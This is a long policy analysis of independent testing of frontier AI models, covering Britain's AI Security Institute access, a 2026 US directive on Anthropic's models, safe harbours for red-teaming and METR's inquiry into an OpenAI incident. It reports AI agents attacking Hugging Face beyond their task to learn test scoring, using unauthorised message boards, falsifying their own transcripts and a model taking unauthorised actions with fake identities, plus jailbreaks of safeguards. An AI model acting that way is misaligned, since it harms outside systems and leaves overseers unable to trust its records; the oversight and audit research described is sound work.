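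Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, which lawyers had thought might enforce the 2023 promises.

The companies have since agreed to some dates, which the 2023 signatories never did. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors could therefore start a month before there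 are any standards to audit against, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

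## What access did the UK taskforce obtain?

On 12 June 2023, nearly six weeks before the White House commitments, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. By January 2025 a British government body had tested at least one unreleased model from each company, over a connection to the companies' own computers and without receiving the weights. In 2026 it became clear that this access depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

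### What "early or priority" left open

The promise came out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023 with the heads of the three companies. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got each of them to agree that a new government taskforce could test their latest models before release. His public wording was weaker. In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said the access would be "early or priority", would be for research and safety, and would help build better evaluations.

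Early access presumably means access before the public gets the model. Priority access could mean only that government researchers are served before other customers once the model is on sale, perhaps with higher query limits. Because of the word "or", a company could keep the promise without showing the government an unreleased model. Sunak also didn't say how long testers would have, whether they could fine-tune a model or inspect its internals, or who could publish the results.

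Neither the government nor the companies published any terms. A week later, TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share, and Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* warned that the pledge didn't necessarily mean complete access to the models and their code. TIME reports that officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

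### A start-up inside government

The Foundation Model Taskforce would use the access. The government modelled it on its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023.

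Hogarth's case for the taskforce was close to what GPT-4's critics had been saying. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that OpenAI had made an "earnest effort" to assess GPT-4's safety in its system card, but that the public couldn't keep relying on companies "marking their own homework". The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) also records that after 11 weeks Hogarth had ten people with real expertise in frontier AI and was competing with private employers who offered ten times the salary.

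The taskforce made up for some of this with partners, including ARC Evals, which had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that it had a practising family doctor and that he would add more members, but he defended starting with national security because the risks there seemed most urgent.

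Hogarth had his own conflict of interest because he had invested in some AI companies. He told the committee that he had gone through every investment with the department's most senior civil servant and agreed on measures such as selling shares. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, suggested that the department publish the details, and Hogarth welcomed the idea.

The taskforce's first progress report described the access in stronger terms than Sunak had, stating that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access" so that nothing would constrain its researchers' evaluations (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It did not define "deep". It said the taskforce would have the computing power for fine-tuning and interpretability research, but interpretability research requires access to a model's internals, which the companies had not publicly agreed to give.

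Hogarth's preferred measure of progress was the team's combined experience of frontier AI. It was 50 years in early September, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 by the end of October. The increase shows that the taskforce was recruiting quickly, but not whether it had obtained any models to test.

### Bargaining over the weights

In the weeks after Sunak's speech, British officials asked the companies for full access to their models' weights. The companies refused. Handing the weights to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. TIME reports that the government dropped the request once officials realized they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and that officials privately conceded it had been a mistake to ask.

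Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that officials were still negotiating with the companies in the autumn over how to examine the models. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs* reported that the companies were reluctant partly because sharing the internals could reveal proprietary information. The "deep model access" in the September report therefore seems to have been at best a hope.

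Testing on a company's own servers also meant that the company could watch and, as noted earlier, might train its model to pass. The two sides reached a compromise, in which:

- the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests
- individual testers would not have to identify themselves
- the testers would not type classified information into the models

This deals with much of the snooping problem if the companies keep their word. But the testers had no technical proof that nobody was keeping logs. The sealed hardware in Google's 2026 trial was meant to supply that proof.

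The ban on classified information also changed what the tests could show. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can give detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one. That seems right for general laboratory skills, but it is less certain if the developer has removed texts about dangerous viruses from the training data. The model could then answer the harmless questions well and look more dangerous than it is.

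### Bletchley and the new institute

According to Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), nine AI companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit on 1–2 November 2023 to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before and after release. The agreement removed the ambiguity of "early or priority" access, since testing was now supposed to start before release. It also included more companies. It was still voluntary, and agreeing to "work with" governments did not give them the right to test anything.

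A few paragraphs later in his report, Hogarth described the promise in stronger terms, writing that the companies had agreed that governments "should test their models before they are released". A company might have accepted the first version while expecting to decide, for each model, whether there was time for a test.

Sunak also made the taskforce permanent. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the new body's job as testing the safety of emerging types of AI, and named the US, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. The AI Safety Institute, usually shortened to AISI, planned tests in four areas:

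1. **Misuse:** whether a model makes chemical, biological or cyber attacks much easier.
2. **Effects on society:** how using a model affects people, and what they use it for.
3. **Autonomy:** whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful models.
4. **Safeguards:** how well the protections around a model withstand attack.

In February 2024 Hogarth announced that the institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the companies or the models.

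### Did the companies give access before release in 2024?

The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2024 that the Bletchley commitments seemed not to have been kept. Citing Politico, it said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Its main example was Claude 3, which it called the most powerful publicly available language model. Anthropic had given the institute no time to test Claude 3 before releasing it.

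Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not deny this in the reply that the newsletter quotes. He called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". His point has some merit, because a developer may change a model until days before launch, and a government team needs time with a version close to the final one, as the Alignment Research Center's experience with GPT-4 had shown. But the companies knew about these difficulties when they made the promise at Bletchley.

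Hogarth, however, said that testing had begun on models from "companies", in the plural, which fits poorly with the claim that only one had given access. Both could be true if the institute counted models it had tested between an update and a wider launch, or if some of its work was on unannounced models. If the institute had promised to keep an unreleased model secret, it couldn't easily rebut a report that it had no access to one.

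Whether anyone broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. If Anthropic gave the institute priority access to Claude 3 after launch, it kept the June 2023 pledge as Sunak worded it. Releasing the model without a prior test is much harder to reconcile with the Bletchley agreement, unless Claude 3 didn't count as "next generation". Meta was not one of the three companies in the June pledge.

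Later evidence suggests that the newsletter described a slow start. By January 2025, according to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. Three unnamed people told the magazine that Google's Gemini Ultra was one of those tested before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had stated in their launch documents that the institute tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively, before release. So all three companies from Sunak's speech had by then given early access at least once. But the institute may have tested as many as 13 of the models only after their public launch.

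### What the tests found

The AI Safety Institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests on models that were already public. This was an advantage for verification, because other researchers could try similar tests on the same products. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, published that month, reported more than 30 technical researchers.

The institute then began running joint tests with the US AI Safety Institute. TIME reports that a version of Claude did better than any other model the institutes had tested on software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get round its built-in safeguards. The second finding became public even though it was unwelcome to the developer.

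Much less is publicly known about the test of Gemini Ultra. TIME was the first to report that it had taken place, and two of the magazine's sources said it had found no significant risks that weren't already known.

Irving said the institute can identify dangers but can't certify that a model is safe, because the science of testing is "not strong enough" to rule out all risks. He thought some of the experiments that would give more confidence could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had then. The institute also lacked the equipment and expertise to study a frontier model's weights. He told TIME that if it built a team that could, it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely".

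On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the US to get the model for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts cited them widely.

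AISI also published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. When a government publishes the same kind of test for rival companies' models, readers can compare them in a way that no developer's own report allows. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, a 2026 article from CEPA, a US think tank on European policy, described the institute as respected in both Washington and Brussels.

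### The American directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations defending their own systems. In the weeks before the launch, the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. These details come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which doesn't give the institute's share of the hours.

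Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off the models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the finding was genuine but provided little evidence of any danger specific to Fable 5. It was also compatible with the testers' earlier result, since the jailbreak was narrow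 rather than universal.

The order's wording covered British officials too. The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements whether the institute was still testing the models when the order arrived. Chatham House argued in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that such restrictions shut out foreign safety institutes, among others, and that this weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

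The restrictions ended in stages:

- **26 June:** the US government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- **30 June:** it lifts the export controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 becomes available worldwide again.

To achieve this, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with its testers, and computing power for their research. The announcement contains no matching promise to Britain. OpenAI was under similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

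Export lawyers doubted that the directive was lawful, because people access an AI model remotely and nobody ships it abroad, but it worked while it lasted. The companies' own government could stop them from keeping their pledge of June 2023. TIME had suggested in early 2025 that the institute's selling point might be its stability, far from the political uncertainty in Washington. That stability extended to its staff and budget but not to its access to models.

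### Shut out again in September

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the institute to test beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had the previous week tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

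Anthropic gave no reason. In July the institute had published an account of Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions, including using fake identities in a cybersecurity test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not linked its decision to those findings. The company may have been punishing a critical tester, but pressure from Washington is at least as plausible an explanation, given the events of June.

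On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. A grudge held by Anthropic would not explain OpenAI's decision. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that account is right, at least some of the refusals were not really the companies' choice.

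The coverage also reopened the dispute of 2024. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. More than two years earlier, the AI Safety Newsletter had said that Claude 3 was kept from the institute before launch. At least one of these accounts is wrong or depends on an unusual meaning of "major".

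Here are the best-documented cases in which someone has said whether the institute tested a particular model before release:

| Model | Tested before release? | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Yes | Unnamed sources, in TIME |
| Claude 3 | No | AI Safety Newsletter |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Anthropic, in TIME |
| o1 | Yes | OpenAI, in TIME |
| Fable 5 | Yes, its safeguards | Anthropic |
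| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | British government, in ITPro |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Financial Times, in ITPro |

### How much can the public rely on a government tester?

A government tester has advantages that a university group or private evaluator would struggle to match. AISI hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says its sets of tests took thousands of hours to build. It can also consult people who know how real weapons programmes and cyberattacks work. Even if these experts can't type secrets into a model, they can choose better questions and recognise a dangerous answer. AISI takes no fee from the developers. The Star puts AISI's public funding at £360 million, while its American counterpart will get about $10 million this year.

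The money does not make the institute fully independent, because Britain has little legal power over US-based companies and the institute needs their goodwill. TIME found that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them. Irving said that such a relationship was "hard to avoid" under a purely voluntary system. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the EU's AI Office, by contrast, has published legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, though companies are wary of opening up to a body that also regulates them. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before the 2024 election, but had put none before Parliament by January 2025.

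The institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Some of this secrecy is justified, as it was when OpenAI's experts tested early versions of GPT-4 for weapons advice. But it means people outside government have to trust the institute much as they had to trust OpenAI in March 2023. The institute deserves more trust than OpenAI did because it doesn't sell the model, but it still has reasons to be tactful, and outsiders can't tell when this has affected a report.

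Sometimes the public learns of a government's assessment only from the company whose product was assessed. After the June dispute, Anthropic wrote that researchers at the US government's testing centre had examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have agreed, but readers of the announcement can't tell what they tried, how long they had, or whether they expressed any reservations.

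The institute has published enough to show that secrecy isn't always necessary. It made public its findings on Mythos and its July report on Mythos 5, and in May 2024 it released a free tool that others can use to run their own tests. But the tool doesn't let anyone repeat a test on an unreleased model, and because the institute publishes results case by case, readers see only the tests that somebody decided to disclose.

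The institute could publish more without helping an attacker. For each model, it could state the date it got access, the version, the number of days it had, whether it could fine-tune the model or switch off the safeguards, and whether the company asked for changes to the report. This list would have settled the argument about Claude 3. It would also have shown in September 2026 that a model the British government had not tested was on sale, without the need for a leak to a newspaper.

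## Can a tester who depends on the developer give independent evidence?

Even a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access, as it found when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access. Most other outside testers depend on developers even more, because the developer usually picks them, agrees the questions with them, sets the time and has a say in what they publish. They can still produce good evidence, though a report of serious problems is easier to trust than a report of none.

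### What a developer would have to give up

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, set out six conditions for useful scrutiny by people the developer doesn't employ. The initials spell ASPIRE:

- **Access** to the model, related versions and information about how the developer built it.
- **Searching attitude:** testers look for unknown problems instead of working through a fixed list.
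- **Proportionality:** riskier models get more scrutiny.
- **Independence:** the developer gives up some control over the process.
- **Resources:** testers have enough time, money and computing power.
- **Expertise** in AI and in specialist fields such as biological weapons.

They cite Volkswagen as an example of what can go wrong with a fixed list, because it designed cars that met emissions standards only during regulators' tests. To show why independence matters, they cite Enron, an American energy company whose auditors failed to report its fraud partly because they were not independent of its management.

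Independence is probably the hardest condition for a company to accept, because the company must give up some control over four decisions. A developer that chooses and pays the testers can press them to be friendly. If it sets the questions and methods, it can put important topics off-limits. If it decides who gets access, it "holds de-facto veto power over any scrutinizing activity". And if it controls the results, it can keep them from people who could act on them.

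Of the four, access seems to matter most in practice, because a tester without the model can't make use of any other freedom.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments promote competition among testers and reward teams that expose flaws. They also wanted standard contracts, so that companies couldn't impose unreasonable confidentiality agreements. For the frontier models of 2023 they recommended at least six months of outside testing before release, about as long as the evaluation of GPT-4 had taken. But in 2025 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the British institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Six months of testing would now be hard to fit between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later, so testers would still have been working on the first model when the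 second was ready.

### Testing without permission

A researcher can avoid the developer's selection process by testing a public model as an ordinary customer, but this often breaks the developer's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking. A company could sue a researcher or close their account without giving a reason.

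The paper reported account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, one of its authors, had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without warning or explanation. Its terms included a warning to users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

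Fear of such reactions also affected research that went ahead. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts, or studied milder attacks than the ones that worried them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do the work. It may understate the problem because it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether.

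"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its policy for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

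Longpre and colleagues respond to the objection that attackers would claim to be researchers. They say the protection depends on what a person did, so an attacker who broke the rules would not qualify. This works for the legal promise, because a court can examine the record afterwards. It works less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide while suspicious prompts are still arriving. For accounts, they propose that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

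OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, though the scope remained unclear. Safe harbours were still not standard in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended that governments and developers create them for good-faith research and audits.

A safe harbour would help researchers most with publishing unwelcome results, because they would have to give the developer advance notice but wouldn't need its approval. It would help less with checking the developer's claims, because it wouldn't give researchers access to an unreleased model, the training data or a version without safety filters.

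### Why developers want to keep control

Goyal and colleagues report that companies resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. The law can also limit access. Export controls, for example, may prevent a foreign auditor from seeing certain information.

Charnock and colleagues add practical worries. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone has to set up and supervise the access, and a long evaluation can delay a release. A tester who can fine-tune the model and study its safety filters will learn ways around those filters, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

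The list of security risks includes damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. Reputational damage doesn't belong there, because finding such behaviour is a large part of an evaluation's purpose. But a contract can easily mix the two kinds of risk. A clause that lets the company remove "sensitive" information could stop a tester from publishing instructions for an attack, and also from saying that the attack worked.

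In other industries, such as financial auditing, an outsider reads confidential records and publishes an opinion on them. "Frontier AI Auditing" similarly proposes that the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, get the full report, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. On this approach, security is a good reason to vet testers and withhold some details, but not to let the developer pick whichever qualified tester it likes best or decide how serious a problem sounds.

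### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face and got into its systems. OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of the investigation. The table sorts those terms by the four decisions that Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to have less control over.

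| Decision | What OpenAI and METR arranged |
|---|---|
| Who investigates, and who pays | Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Questions and methods | Seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI defined, 26 June to 13 July. METR did its own analysis |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI supplied the data, and METR could not query the main model |
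| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms in outline. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

Six questions covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. METR concluded that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

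This is useful to know, but it puts some of the blame on the test. The agreement left out how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, which might have reflected worse on the company. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The chosen dates excluded most of the period since May when, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training, as well as a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

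About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read what the agents had written and done but couldn't change an instruction and see whether the model behaved differently.

#### How the evidence improved

METR's access was much better at the end than at the beginning. For the first visit, in late July, OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It added about 200 more during the visit. Late on the last day, it supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate.

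On the second visit, METR tested how complete this material was. It took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had sent them, but found only three in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that METR could understand. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. It concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week of the attack.

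The new material also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two visits, as it was free to do, the published report would have omitted this. METR would still have warned readers that its data were incomplete, but it couldn't have told them what the missing data contained.

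#### What METR established

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test would be scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Around 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, though METR found only small-scale trials of the technique.

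METR also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis, because the transcripts were far too long for its three investigators to read. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR caught it making mistakes and describing malicious behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also hindered the analysis until the company switched them off for METR, which it would not have done for a researcher with a safe harbour but no invitation.

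#### What OpenAI could change

The draft that METR gave OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR's report marks such gaps and states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing, which they could not do for the experts' findings in the GPT-4 system card.

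OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR writes that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't make a tester independent, because the tester still needs the company's cooperation next time.

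This pressure favours gentler reports, so it can't explain why METR reported that 700 agents had joined an attack, many of them knowing that it was out of bounds, and those findings are convincing. The pressure could have affected what METR played down, though, and outsiders can't measure that. If METR had worked on the same terms and found nothing seriously wrong, readers would have had much less reason to believe that result.

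A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and thought the law should compel companies to grant this after serious incidents. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting METR back twice and for sharing raw reasoning that companies normally keep secret. But it could have refused at any point, whereas crash investigators don't need an airline's consent.

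METR itself had proposed a broader investigation in the days before its first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a full inquiry into whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far the auditor had to take the company's word. "Frontier AI Auditing" sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

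| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals, safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs |
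| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring systems, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The estimated price is $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels, all "with very high uncertainty".

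AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when the paper appeared in January 2026. One of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if people invested heavily in the methods.

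METR's work at OpenAI doesn't fit any one level of the scheme. The investigators spent less time than AAL-1 normally requires and couldn't query the main model. But they saw more than a thousand transcripts with the raw reasoning, spoke to nine researchers, and checked for themselves how complete the data were. In those respects, their work was closer to AAL-2. They still had to accept OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't edited the transcripts.

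The incident supports one of the paper's main arguments, that auditors should examine a whole company as well as its products. An accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the company if a riskier model is running elsewhere. Most of the agents at OpenAI ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, so an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have missed the model that did most of the damage.

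The paper also proposes ways to reduce the developer's influence over auditors. It would ban fees that depend on the result and, from AAL-3 upward, require the money to come from someone other than the company. It calls for research into other ways of paying auditors, because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. The White House accord of September 2026 nevertheless has each company hire its own auditor.

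Perhaps the most useful idea is that an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. At present a refusal does the company little harm, because the public sees either no report or a narrower one.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be careful with their advice to companies on how much auditing to buy, though it doesn't make their levels less useful for describing an audit.

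### Has law replaced permission?

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for meeting them, as CSET explains. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer can therefore decline the Code's terms on outside evaluators, but it is still bound by the Act.

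Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for "systemic risk", such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown its model to be about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts.

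The first exception is fairly narrow for the strongest models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the new model to score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company also mustn't know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. A model that sets new records would normally fail this test, but a smaller, cheaper version could pass. But the company makes the comparison itself, and the older model can be one that never had a full risk assessment, if it was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025. The second exception worries me more in practice than as written, because evaluators are scarce and may turn down a job that gives them only a few days.

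The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. METR would probably qualify, despite the free credits. But its case also shows what the definition leaves out, since an evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions and still rely on the company for the evidence behind them and for permission to publish that evidence.

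Charnock and colleagues try to pin down the Code's vague wording on access. "Appropriate" access can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they propose an Access Level for each:

- **AL1, for best practice:** black-box access and minimal information. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2, for the state of the art:** a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information. This might suit a model with significantly greater abilities.
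- **AL3, for more innovative methods:** full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune, and comprehensive information. This might suit a very large jump in ability, or a case where the release depends on the result.

The Access Levels describe only what an evaluator gets, whereas the AALs describe how far a reader can rely on the conclusions. The Access Levels would help an evaluator and a company say what they disagree about, but they are the researchers' interpretation and don't bind the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules. The Future of Life Institute quotes examples of access from the Code that include a model's activations and gradients, which go well beyond AL1. A company that offered only AL1 could still argue that this was appropriate for its model.

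The Code also does more to inform the regulator than the public. It calls for evaluations that others can reproduce, but a company may show that its evaluations are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and methods. Officials could then check a result that other researchers still couldn't repeat.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an outside audit. "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends that auditors check companies against these frameworks, which give them definite criteria. However, the paper's comparison of policies from seven large developers found that they covered information security fully but misuse and unintended behaviour only partly. A company also writes its own framework, so an auditor who confirms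 that the company followed it hasn't shown that the rules were strict enough.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation and did not have to be reported. The only outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it.
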